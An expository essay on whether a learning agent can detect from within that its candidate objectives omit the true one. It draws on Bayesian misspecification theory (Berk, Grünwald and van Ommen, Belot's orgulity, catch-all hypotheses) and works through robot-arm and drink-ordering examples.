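# Can an agent detect from within that its own objective is misspecified?

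## What does it mean for the true objective to lie outside an agent's hypotheses?

An objective, or reward function, is a rule that scores outcomes or actions. An artificial agent picks the actions that score highest, so if the rule leaves out something people care about, the agent will competently do the wrong thing. Some researchers therefore propose agents without a fixed objective. The designer gives the agent a set of candidate objectives, called its hypothesis class. The agent assigns each candidate a probability, then shifts probability towards the candidates that best explain people's behaviour. This design guards against settling on the wrong candidate too early. It helps much less when the right objective is missing from the set, and it is far from obvious that the agent could detect this itself.

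*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm working close to a person. She pushes the arm away because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has no way to represent distance from people, but it does track its distance to the table, which the push happens to change. So the robot concludes that it should move closer to the table.

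The arithmetic behind this mistake is short. The robot gives each path a cost (a reward with the sign reversed), which is a weighted sum of features such as distance to the table. Write Φ for the list of feature totals along a path and θ for the list of weights. After a push, the robot compares the path that the push produces with the path it had planned, and adjusts its weights:

new θ = old θ − α × (Φ of the pushed path − Φ of the planned path)

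The number α sets the size of the step. Only features in the list can enter the formula, so the rule interprets every push as information about those features. If a sideways push also lowers the arm a little, the rule interprets it as a request about the table, and the part of the push that concerned the person has no effect on the update.

### Learning an objective from behaviour

The robot is doing a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The observed behaviour may be a full demonstration of a task, a correction like the push, or a choice between two options.

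In the Bayesian version, the agent begins with a prior, a probability for each candidate objective before it has seen any data. Each candidate also comes with a likelihood: the probability that a person with that objective would behave as this person did. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the agent's probabilities once it has taken the data into account:

P(θ | behaviour) = P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

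The sum at the end includes only the candidate objectives, so their posterior probabilities add up to one whatever the person does, and an objective that started with no probability never gains any. This is why Bobu and colleagues argue that tracking uncertainty does not solve the robot's problem. Even a robot with a careful posterior can only use it to compare its hypotheses with each other, not to tell whether any of them is right.

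To compute a likelihood, the agent needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's objective produces her behaviour. People do not always choose what is best by their own lights, so the usual model makes better actions more probable without making them certain. If R(a) is the reward of action a under some objective, then

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × R(a))

where β is the rationality parameter. Take two actions whose rewards differ by one unit. With β = 0 the person picks between them at random. With β = 1 she picks the better one about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, she becomes a perfect optimiser. In most applications the designer fixes β in advance. What the agent compares with the data is thus always a package, an objective together with a human model, and either part can be wrong.

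An assistance game makes this kind of learning part of a shared task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it, under the name CIRL, as a game between a person and a robot with identical payoffs. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ. Only the person knows θ, but both players know the prior over it. Since both receive the same reward, the robot gains by learning what the person wants and the person gains by teaching it, so neither behavior has to be programmed. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this structure and has the players take turns. The robot starts each step with a prior over θ and updates it to a posterior after seeing the person act. Because the starting prior is common knowledge, the person can work out what the robot now believes, given a policy that explains her actions, and choose her next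 action accordingly.

The size of the candidate set in such a game varies widely. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier small-scale studies used around ten reward parameters or fewer, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons, while its own environment has about 10^400. The larger set lets the assistant represent far more goals, but even a set this large can omit what a person cares about. The game's definition excludes this possibility by assuming that the person's θ comes from the same set over which the robot holds its prior.

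### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

Statisticians have a strict definition of the situation that the game excludes. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of its parameters. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls the model correctly specified if the data come from one member of the family, and misspecified if they come from none. A poor prior matters less as data accumulate, but Jewson warns that more data generally cannot fix misspecification.

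Almost every model is misspecified by this standard, so learning only that its model is misspecified would tell an agent very little. The distance between the true objective and the closest hypothesis matters more. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to detect cases where the person's actual cost function is far from every candidate, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

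The strict definition also concerns data, and a model with the wrong objective can still fit the data. Suppose the furniture were arranged so that every movement of the robot's arm away from the person brought it closer to the table by the same amount. She would then push the arm in the same way whether she meant "stay away from me" or "stay near the table". The robot's model of her pushes could be correctly specified even though its objective was wrong, and the error would become apparent only after someone moved the table.

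In *Bayesian Theory* (1994), José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three ways the truth can relate to a list of models, M. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, describe the three cases in terms of whatever produces the data. They call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list but nobody knows which entry it is, or if the error from missing the truth is negligible compared with other errors.

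A problem is M-complete if a true model exists but nobody can write it down in a usable form, because it is too complicated or some of its parts are unknown. One can still reason about the true model, for instance by asking how far an approximation falls short of it.

In an M-open problem there is no true model to state. Clarke and colleagues give the example of the collected works of Shakespeare, read as a sequence of letters. Somebody produced the sequence, and a program might guess the next letter better than chance, but they argue that it makes no sense to model the mechanism that generated it. They put a consumer's purchases over time in the same class. The boundaries between classes are not sharp, because some M-complete problems have approximations so good that they can be treated as M-closed in practice, while in others the truth is so hard to approximate that its existence is no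 help.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, draw the lines differently. They call a problem M-open when the analysts know that the truth is missing from the list but cannot write it down, perhaps only for lack of time or expertise. A problem is M-complete when the analysts have a fuller model but use the simpler ones for convenience. Much of what Clarke and colleagues call M-complete is therefore M-open under these definitions. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, follow Bernardo and Smith in calling the fuller model the "actual belief model". It is rich enough to capture what the analysts know and are unsure of, and criticism has found no substantial fault in it. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) likewise treats whether anyone has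 formulated an acceptable belief model as the main difference. The distinction then depends on the analysts' progress, and a problem could move from M-open to M-complete with the same data once they formulate such a model.

Many authors drop the middle case. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) calls a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list and M-open if it is not. Jewson uses M-open for any updating with a model that the user knows is wrong, and even Yao and colleagues use the term broadly in their abstract.

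From here on, "misspecified" covers every case in which the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses, and "M-open" covers only those in which no true model can be stated at all. The difference matters for human preferences. The woman beside the robot arm has a definite wish, but the robot lacks the feature that would express it. From the robot's side this is an M-complete problem, and an engineer could fix it by adding the feature. But a person whose wishes contradict one another, or who forms them as she goes along, may have no reward function for an engineer to add. Bobu and colleagues exclude this possibility in the 2020 paper by assuming that the person has a consistent ordering of outcomes, which some cost function could in principle express. Assistance games also exclude it, since the person in them knows θ.

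### Detection from within, diagnosis and action

An agent detects misspecification from within if it relies only on its own observations, hypotheses and computations, and nobody tells it of the error. A push or a drink order counts as an observation, but an engineer who reads the robot's feature list and spots the omission is helping from outside.

Vehtari and Ojanen point out that the Bayesian framework cannot by itself guarantee that a model is adequate for its purpose, and that a grossly misspecified model may describe the problem very poorly. Statisticians treat assessing adequacy as a separate task, called model criticism. A human ordinarily does this, drawing on a great deal of knowledge that the model lacks. For example, she can look at a chart of the errors and wonder whether the time of day matters. An agent that criticises its own model has only what its designer put into it and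 what it has seen since.

The robot arm could start to detect that its objective is misspecified from the effort a person puts into pushing it. A person who wanted the arm lower would push it straight down. This person pushed mostly sideways, which takes more effort than lowering the arm requires, so the push looks odd under every objective the robot can represent.

An odd push alone is not enough to determine which part of the robot's model is wrong. The robot may lack a feature, or its features may be fine and the person clumsy, in which case the error is in the human model and β should be lower. Bobu and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise in the person's behavior. They expect this to happen more often as the hypothesis class becomes more expressive, because a rich class usually contains something that fits a single input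 tolerably well. Their remedy is to collect much more input, since each piece may fit some hypothesis, but eventually no single hypothesis will fit them all.

Whether the agent acts on what it has noticed is a separate question. In the 2018 experiments, in which people pushed a real robot arm, the robot learned less from a push the less relevant it seemed to the features the robot knew. If the robot had been certain that a push was irrelevant, the rule would have left its weights unchanged. This response is sensible and requires no idea of what the person wanted. But an agent might also compute that all its hypotheses fit badly and carry on regardless, because its planner uses only the posterior, which still ranks one hypothesis highest. It may be better for the agent to ask, wait, or let a person turn it off, a choice that researchers study in a small model called the off-switch game.

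### A robot that takes drink orders

A much simpler machine makes it possible to work through these matters by hand. A robot takes 100 drink orders from one person and considers two objectives. If "prefers coffee" is right, she orders coffee 80% of the time. If "prefers tea" is right, she orders coffee 20% of the time. Each percentage already combines an objective with a human model, since it describes someone who likes one drink better and sometimes orders the other. (In the formula for the human model, a β of about 1.4 produces the 80% if the preferred drink is worth one unit more.)

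The person actually wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and she always orders what she wants. She places 60 orders in the morning and 40 in the evening, so the robot's log contains 60 coffees and 40 teas. The log also gives the hour of each order, but neither objective refers to the hour.

Real purchases may well be M-open, as Clarke and colleagues hold. This example is M-complete by construction, because a true rule exists and can be written in one line, but the robot's two hypotheses cannot express it. A programmer could make the problem M-closed by adding a third objective, coffee in the morning and tea in the evening without exception. Adding "mildly prefers coffee", meaning she chooses coffee 60% of the time, would be a worse repair, because it would match the totals in the log exactly but the robot would still bring her the wrong drink on many evenings.

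## What does an agent come to believe when none of its hypotheses is right?

After 100 orders, the drink robot is all but certain that the person prefers coffee. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for its two objectives. A coffee order is four times as likely under "prefers coffee" (80%) as under "prefers tea" (20%), so each coffee multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers coffee" by 4, and each tea divides them by 4. With 60 coffees and 40 teas in the log, the odds are

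4^60 ÷ 4^40 = 4^20 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

or about a trillion to one. Yet the winning objective is wrong every evening. A robot that acts on it and always brings coffee expects to bring the wrong drink about 20 times in the next 100, and will in fact do so about 40 times.

Neither hypothesis predicted the log well. This exact sequence of orders had a probability of about 1.7 × 10^-34 under "prefers coffee" and about 1.5 × 10^-46 under "prefers tea". Any long sequence is improbable under a noisy hypothesis, but a constant 60% chance of coffee would have made this one about 35,000 times more probable than "prefers coffee" did. Given the hours, the person's actual rule made it certain. Neither the constant 60% chance nor the actual rule is on the robot's list of hypotheses. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, so the posterior would have been the same if both probabilities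 had been a million times smaller.

Gelman and Shalizi (2011) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that, for a Bayesian agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". But the agent follows a definite rule in choosing among the hypotheses it has.

### Berk's theorem

The rule uses the KL divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If q is the true distribution and p is a hypothesis, then

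D(q, p) = the average of log(q(x) ÷ p(x)) over data x drawn from q

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as p predicts worse. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Leave the hour aside for now and treat each order as coffee with probability 0.6. The divergences per order are then

"prefers coffee": 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats

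"prefers tea": 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.382 nats

"Prefers coffee" is closer to the truth by 0.277 nats, so each order adds an average of 0.277 to the log odds in its favor. Over 100 orders that adds up to 27.7, which multiplies the odds by e^27.7, again about 10^12.

The general result is due to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. As data accumulate, the posterior retreats into a set of parameter values that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. These are the values with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) explains, and for many well-behaved families there is only one. The result requires independent observations from a single fixed distribution, along with some technical conditions on the likelihoods. (If the agent's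 actions influence its data, which hypothesis is closest can depend on how it acts, a case that *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses.)

For a short list like the robot's, the law of large numbers is enough to prove it. The average gain in log odds per order settles down to the difference between the two divergences, so the log odds grow in proportion to the number of orders, and any prior that gives the closer hypothesis some probability will eventually lose its influence. Gelman and Shalizi give the approximate form for n observations:

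posterior of θ ≈ prior of θ × exp(−n × (D(θ) − D*))

where D(θ) is the divergence of hypothesis θ and D* is the smallest divergence in the class. Only the excess over D* enters the formula, so D* itself, the distance from the truth to the best hypothesis, has no effect on the posterior. The robot illustrates this too. If the comparison takes the hour into account, the person's behaviour is fully predictable and both hypotheses look much worse, with divergences of 0.778 and 1.055 nats. The gap is still 0.277, and the robot is exactly as confident as before.

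A blend of the two hypotheses, with a weight of two thirds on "prefers coffee" and one third on "prefers tea", would have predicted the totals perfectly, with coffee at 60%. Bayesian updating does not stop at those weights, because the agent assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses is true for all the orders.

### Ties and large classes

Two hypotheses can also be equally far from the truth. In *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, Giordano (2025) describes an agent that considers only two possibilities for a fair coin, a 45% and a 55% chance of heads. The agent becomes nearly certain of one of them rather than remaining undecided, and chance determines which.

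The same would happen to the drink robot if the person chose coffee or tea with equal probability each time. The odds in favor of coffee are 4 to the power *d*, where *d* is the number of coffees minus the number of teas. After 100 orders, there is about a 37% chance that the two counts differ by at least 10, which makes the odds at least a million to one for one of the drinks. With more orders, the typical difference grows, and so does the robot's confidence. But the difference also keeps returning to zero, so the robot would swing back and forth indefinitely between near-certainty about coffee and near-certainty about tea. Berk had already shown that the posterior need not converge if several hypotheses tie, and in *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) he gave conditions under which it settles on a single point.

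Giordano traces the overconfidence to the factor n in the exponent, but doubts that one could simply remove it. The same factor lets an agent with enough data distinguish two hypotheses that differ very slightly.

Berk's theorem does not establish how fast the posterior approaches the best hypothesis, or what happens in very rich classes, such as one that contains every smooth curve. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) answered both questions in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. They again assume independent observations from one distribution, and a best hypothesis at a finite divergence from the truth. They add two conditions that depend on a radius ε, which shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The prior must give a probability of at least exp(−L × n × ε²), for some constant L, to hypotheses almost as good as the best one. The class must also not be too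 complex, measured by how many sets of a certain kind are needed to cover it. Under these conditions, the total posterior probability of hypotheses further than a fixed multiple of ε from the best one goes to zero.

The complexity condition is essential. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior assigns positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, but the posterior still fails to concentrate there.

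In a more reassuring case, Kleijn and van der Vaart apply the theorem to an analyst who fits a curve to data and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the analyst still recovers the right curve, because the false assumption does not affect the quantity the analyst wants to know.

### When the posterior misses the best hypothesis

Even with only two hypotheses, learning is slower when neither is true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, work through a case with the same numbers as the drink robot example, where the hypotheses are 20% and 80% and the true rate is 60%. After 50 observations, the posterior still has about a one in ten chance of favouring the worse hypothesis. If the true rate were 80%, that chance would be negligible. The drink robot would recover with more orders.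 But in a class with very many hypotheses, at least one bad hypothesis is much more likely to be ahead at any given moment.

Their main experiment tests this in linear regression, where the task is to predict a number as a weighted sum of other numbers, called covariates. The agent could use up to 50 covariates, or up to 100 in a second version, but only four mattered. The agent also assumed that the noise had the same variance at every data point, which was true in the control condition. In the other condition, a coin toss decided whether each point was "easy", with every covariate and the outcome exactly zero, or had twice the noise variance of the control condition. About half the points were easy, so the average noise variance was the same in both conditions. The agent's class contained the right formula in both conditions, and its only false assumption in the coin-toss condition was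 that the noise variance was constant.

Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian inference did very well in the control condition. With uneven noise, it put most of its probability on formulas with far too many covariates. With 50 covariates, its squared prediction error stayed at about three times that of the best hypothesis until roughly 100 observations. It was also overconfident, since the errors it predicted were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered with much more data, but recovery took far longer with 100 covariates than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, without proof, that it might never recover with unlimited covariates.

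The easy points can mislead the agent even though they lie exactly on the line it ought to learn, because a blend of many complicated formulas can imitate the uneven noise. The formulas all agree at the easy points, so the blend predicts sharply there, but they disagree elsewhere, so its other predictions are vague. No single formula in the class can do this, so the blend has a higher likelihood than the best single hypothesis, even though the formulas in it are individually poor. The KL theorems do not rule this out, because they require stricter conditions than those that suffice when the model is correct.

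It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen call their setup "evilly chosen" and leave its relevance to real data for further study. When they moved the easy points slightly away from zero, the effect was smaller but persisted. One alternative prior avoided the problem until they raised the share of easy points. They also argue that this kind of failure cannot occur in a convex class, which contains every blend of its members. For the drink robot, such a class would include every coffee rate from 20% to 80%, but for ordinary regression it would include an unmanageable collection of noise distributions. To fix the problem, they give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power below one.

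### Wrong assumptions about a person's options

When an agent learns an objective from a person's behavior, the hypothesis closest in KL divergence is the one that best predicts what she does, which may be a poor guide to what she wants. Gelman and Shalizi observe that a false model's effect on the quantity of interest can range from none to profound. In reward inference the effect is often large. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes the inference as potentially "highly brittle" to errors in the model of the human.

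Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied one such error. To interpret a choice, a robot must assume what else the person could have chosen. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, a cheap plain pack and an expensive, flashy one with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. The robot assumes she saw both and infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

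The error comes from the robot's model of the human. To turn exp(β × R) into a probability, the robot divides it by the sum of the same expression over every option it believes was available. Suppose β is 1 and the robot is comparing two objectives, one that values the plain pack two units more than the flashy pack and one that values the flashy pack two units more. If the robot believes both packs were available, buying the flashy pack has a probability of 12% under the first objective and 88% under the second, so each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 7.4. But if only the flashy pack was available, the probability of buying it was 100% under both objectives, and the purchase is no evidence for either. After ten such purchases, the robot's mistaken belief about the options has brought its odds to nearly 500 million to one in favour of the second objective, even though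 the right objective was on its list throughout.

Freedman and colleagues then ran simulations in four small grid worlds, where a robot had to infer from a demonstrated path how much a simulated person minded lava and long journeys. The robot's candidate objectives always included the true one. They varied which paths the person could demonstrate and which paths the robot assumed the person could demonstrate, and distinguished five kinds of mismatch between the two. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the robot's mistaken assumption happened to help.

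| Options the robot assumed | Where the best path was | Mean regret | Robot's usual confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | In both sets | 0.04 | Too high |
| All of the person's, and others | In both sets | −0.04 | Too low |
| Some of the person's, and others | In both sets | −0.001 | Too high |
| All of the person's, and others | Only in the robot's set | 0.228 | Too low |
| Some of the person's, and others | Only in the robot's set | 2.059 | Mixed |

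Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so the mistake often left the robot's behaviour no worse. Freedman and colleagues also proved that expected regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped between person and robot. Under these conditions, swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain. Real errors may not be balanced in this way, since a shopper who overlooks plain packs will do so every time.

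The mismatch in the last row had a mean regret of about 2 and a worst case of almost 25. In one example, the person could demonstrate only two paths, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. Most of the alternatives the robot imagined she had were shorter and crossed less lava, and none was worse than the path she chose. So the robot concluded that she wanted a long journey through lava, when she wanted the opposite.

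The robot can easily detect one version of the error, in which the person chooses something it believed she could not choose. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour. In all five kinds of error in the table, however, the robot considered the person's choice possible.

### Narrow posteriors

In these simulations, the robot's confidence was a poor guide to how much harm a mismatch did. Some mismatches made the robot overconfident but did almost no harm on average, while another made it underconfident and still did harm. In a separate test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a different path would have avoided the lava. The robot's posterior was too wide, and the robot still acted badly.

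A narrow posterior means only that one hypothesis has predicted the data much better than its rivals. The drink robot would reach the same odds, 4^20, from a log of 27 coffees and 7 teas as from the log of 60 coffees and 40 teas. The first log is 79% coffee, almost exactly what "prefers coffee" predicts, while the second is far from what either hypothesis predicts. The robot could tell the two cases apart by going back to the orders, but not if it keeps only the posterior. At a trillion to one, it also has very little reason to ask the person what she wants.

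More data would only increase its certainty. A theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian agent assigns probability one to converging on the truth. Gelman and Shalizi point out that an agent whose hypotheses are all false does this too, and gives zero probability to the data on which it would fail. The drink robot would therefore see its growing confidence in "prefers coffee" as progress towards the right objective.

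## Can a Bayesian agent doubt its whole set of hypotheses?

The drink robot's two probabilities always add up to one, so "neither objective is right" has a probability of zero, and no order can raise it. The same is true of any agent that obeys the probability axioms and learns only through Bayes' rule. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests may differ. A scientist who uses Bayesian software knows that the model is at best an approximation, but the software computes as if one of its hypotheses were exactly and completely true.

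Such an agent can still be modest about some things. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, and that may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. An agent that sees only the tosses expects to learn the bias and admits that it may never learn the denomination. But it cannot suspect that the coin has a bias it never considered.

### Certainty of success

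The agent must also be certain that its forecasts will be calibrated. Belot explains this with a forecaster who announces each day the probability of snow on the next. Each day is scored 1 if it snows and 0 if it does not. The forecaster counts as calibrated if the average difference between forecast and score shrinks to zero in the long run, both for days with a forecast of at least 50% and for the remaining days. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to failing this test.

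The drink robot shows that this certainty can be wrong. Suppose the person keeps ordering coffee 60% of the time. The robot soon forecasts an 80% chance of coffee for every order, so its average gap settles at 20 percentage points. It was certain before the first order that the gap would vanish, and it is still certain after the hundredth, because no evidence can lower a probability of one. It attributes the shortfall in coffee orders to chance and expects it to end.

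Belot argues that this is a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality, which requires a kind of arrogance he calls "orgulity", an old word for pride. His central example, put in terms of drinks, is an agent who watches a person's endless sequence of orders and has to judge whether she will eventually order only coffee. The agent can't settle this from any finite number of orders, because she might order tea again after any run of coffees, and after any tea she might order only coffee from then on.

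Belot calls an agent open-minded about such a question if, whatever it has seen, some further orders would raise its probability for "yes" to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. We can therefore construct a sequence that alternates forever between orders that raise the probability to at least one half and orders that lower it below one half. On this sequence, the agent changes its mind infinitely often and never converges on the answer.

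These sequences are typical in a sense that Belot takes from topology. It can be described as a game in which two players take turns extending a log, each adding as many orders as they like. A property of the finished log is "typical" if the second player can always bring it about, and a set of logs is "meagre", or negligible, if the second player can always avoid it. The second player can always defeat an open-minded agent by adding, on each turn, one block of orders that raises the agent's probability and another that lowers it. Failure is therefore typical, yet the agent gives it probability zero, by a convergence theorem like Doob's. Adjusting the prior does not help much, because every prior fails on infinitely many sequences.

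The agent's hypotheses in this example already include every possible sequence of orders. Its false confidence comes from the rules of coherent belief, so a larger hypothesis class would not remove it.

### Replies to Belot

One reply is that topology is a poor guide to what an agent should believe. Someone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will approach one half. But in the two-player game the second player can always prevent this by adding enough heads on each turn to push the share above 90%. If rational agents could never give probability one to a meagre set, it would be irrational to believe that any coin is fair.

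Nielsen and Stewart use this example in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* to criticise a demand that Cisewski and colleagues (2018) had attributed to Belot. Cisewski and colleagues had also criticised it, because conditions of this kind lead to extreme beliefs. An agent that gave probability one to everything typical would have to be certain that the share of heads swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. Nielsen and Stewart agree that the demand is untenable, but they read Belot as asking only that rationality sometimes permit an agent to give its own failure a positive probability, not that it require the agent to do so.

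Standard probability theory doesn't let a Bayesian agent doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth, because it assumes countable additivity. This assumption requires the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events to equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti objected that it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If every ticket has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if every ticket has probability zero, the total is zero. Without the assumption, each ticket can have probability zero while some ticket is still certain to win. Elga (2015) argues in *Bayesian humility* that Belot's objection has no force against Bayesians who drop countable additivity, because they are free to doubt that their opinions will converge. Nielsen and Stewart strengthen this reply by proving that some priors without countable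 additivity give a positive probability to every one of their typical failures.

This modesty may not be real, however. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) examine agents of the kind that Nielsen and Stewart construct. One such agent might put 90% of its belief in an ordinary prior and 10% in an unusual one that supplies the doubt. Under the unusual prior, the data should follow one particular sequence. Once the data depart from it, the agent's beliefs are exactly what they would have been under the ordinary prior alone. For some hypotheses, the agent then becomes certain of a falsehood and cannot distinguish this from being certain of a truth. It also makes the same decisions as an agent that never had the doubt. Gong and colleagues conclude that such an agent is not modest in any ordinary sense. This kind of doubt would be useless to a robot with the wrong objective,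 because it would never change the robot's decisions.

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando shows that whether Belot's problem arises depends on the complexity of the question, for agents whose priors rule out no finite run of data. If a finite amount of data always settles the question, such an agent converges to the truth on every sequence. If finite data can establish a "yes" but never a "no", as with "will she ever order tea?", the agent still converges to the truth on typical sequences. The next level of complexity includes questions such as whether she will eventually stop ordering tea. Zaffora Blando proves that this level and every higher one contain questions for which the agent fails to converge to the truth on typical sequences, at least if its prior is computable.

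### The catch-all hypothesis

A more direct remedy is to make the doubt a hypothesis. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed that inference should start from a limited set of "seriously proposed" hypotheses, plus a catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true. The drink robot could assign a probability of 49.5% to each of its two objectives and 1% to the catch-all.

But Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood, and the catch-all hypothesis, "something else is true", doesn't assign a probability to any log of orders. A programmer could supply one anyway. The table shows the catch-all's probability after 100 orders for two such choices, starting from 1%.

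| Log | If the catch-all predicts coffee half the time | If it treats every coffee rate as equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 60 coffees, 40 teas | 99% | 99% |
| 70 coffees, 30 teas | 0.009% | 4% |
| 80 coffees, 20 teas | almost zero | 0.2% |

In the first row the catch-all works well, and the robot concludes that neither objective fits. The second row depends heavily on which likelihood the programmer gives the catch-all. Someone who orders coffee 70% of the time is also missing from the robot's list, yet one version of the catch-all falls almost to zero and the other rises only from 1% to 4%. The third log could come from a person who always orders coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and who happened to place 80 of her orders in the morning. Both of the robot's objectives are wrong about her, yet the catch-all loses probability with either likelihood. Once the catch-all has a likelihood,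 it is a third specific hypothesis, and it detects an error only when it predicts the orders better than the other two do.

Gelman and Shalizi argue that even if one could calculate the catch-all's likelihood, including it would usually change the posterior substantially. In the first row, for example, including it cuts the probability of "prefers coffee" from nearly 100% to about 1%, although coffee remains a trillion times more probable than tea.

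### Adding hypotheses while learning

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) tried to develop Shimony's idea without inventing a likelihood. Their "open-minded Bayesianism" (unrelated to Belot's use of the term) lets an agent adopt new hypotheses as it learns. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, describe several versions of it. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x that remain symbols, so that

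posterior of H = P(H) × P(data | H) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all listed hypotheses + τ × x(data))

When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, the agent takes that hypothesis's prior out of τ. But this approach leaves unknowns in every posterior. The drink robot could still compute that coffee is a trillion times more probable than tea, but not how probable either is or whether the catch-all had become more or less probable. Sterkenburg and de Heide also find it unclear what an indefinite probability means, or how it could limit the prior that a new hypothesis receives.

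The "silent" version drops the catch-all. All its probabilities are conditional on the current list, and the agent takes no position on whether the list contains the truth. If the agent adds a hypothesis with probability 10%, it scales the others down to share the remaining 90%. Sterkenburg and de Heide defend this version against the objection that an agent with no absolute beliefs is hardly Bayesian any more. They argue that it is closer to how statisticians work, since statisticians routinely compute under a model without claiming that the model is true. Several Bayesian writers accordingly require coherence only while the model stays the same.

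A standard Bayesian agent with a finite list of hypotheses is guaranteed to converge on the true one if the list contains it. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that none of the open-minded agents Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed has this guarantee from the moment it adds the true hypothesis. The problem is that new false hypotheses that fit the past too well can keep arriving. After 100 drink orders, for instance, somebody could propose "exactly these 100 orders, then tea forever". This hypothesis gives the recorded orders a probability of one, while "prefers coffee" gives them about 10^-34, so it can become the more probable of the two even with a tiny prior. The next coffee order refutes it, but by then somebody may have proposed another of the same kind.

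Their fix is a "forward-looking" agent that gives new hypotheses no credit for old data. It sets a new hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability the agent itself gave those data, and it limits how much prior probability new hypotheses can take from the catch-all. They prove that, under both rules, the agent's predictions almost surely converge to those of the true hypothesis once it is on the list, whatever other hypotheses are added.

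The drawback is that a good new hypothesis also gets no credit for fitting earlier data. Suppose a programmer adds "coffee in the morning, tea in the evening" after order 100 and gives it a probability of 1%. It fits the existing log perfectly, but that does not raise its probability. Each later morning coffee multiplies its odds relative to "prefers coffee" by 1.25, and each evening tea multiplies them by 5. Six morning coffees and four evening teas move the odds from 99 to 1 against it to about 24 to 1 in its favour, so the drawback is small in this case.

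Somebody still has to supply the new hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide explicitly do not address how people conceive new hypotheses or when an agent should consider them, so an agent could follow their rules perfectly and never notice that it needed a new hypothesis.

### Is model checking Bayesian?

In statistics, the search for a new hypothesis is usually prompted by a model check, which compares the data with what the fitted model predicts. Gelman and Shalizi argue that checking can expose errors that don't show up in the posterior because it lies outside Bayesian inference. A check can show that a model is inadequate before anyone has a better one. They point to physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies showed that Newtonian theory would have to change, although relativity and quantum mechanics did not yet exist.

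Their own work on American elections followed this pattern. They first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state, but graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that it did not. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that the gap in voting between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

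Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, accepts much of this, including that a check is an important way to get beyond the original set of hypotheses, but disputes that the check has to be non-Bayesian. When an analyst sees a pattern in a graph, the mind may be doing Bayesian inference over a large stock of familiar patterns. Kruschke would replace numerical checks with a larger model that contains the suspected pattern, and then estimate how strong the pattern is.

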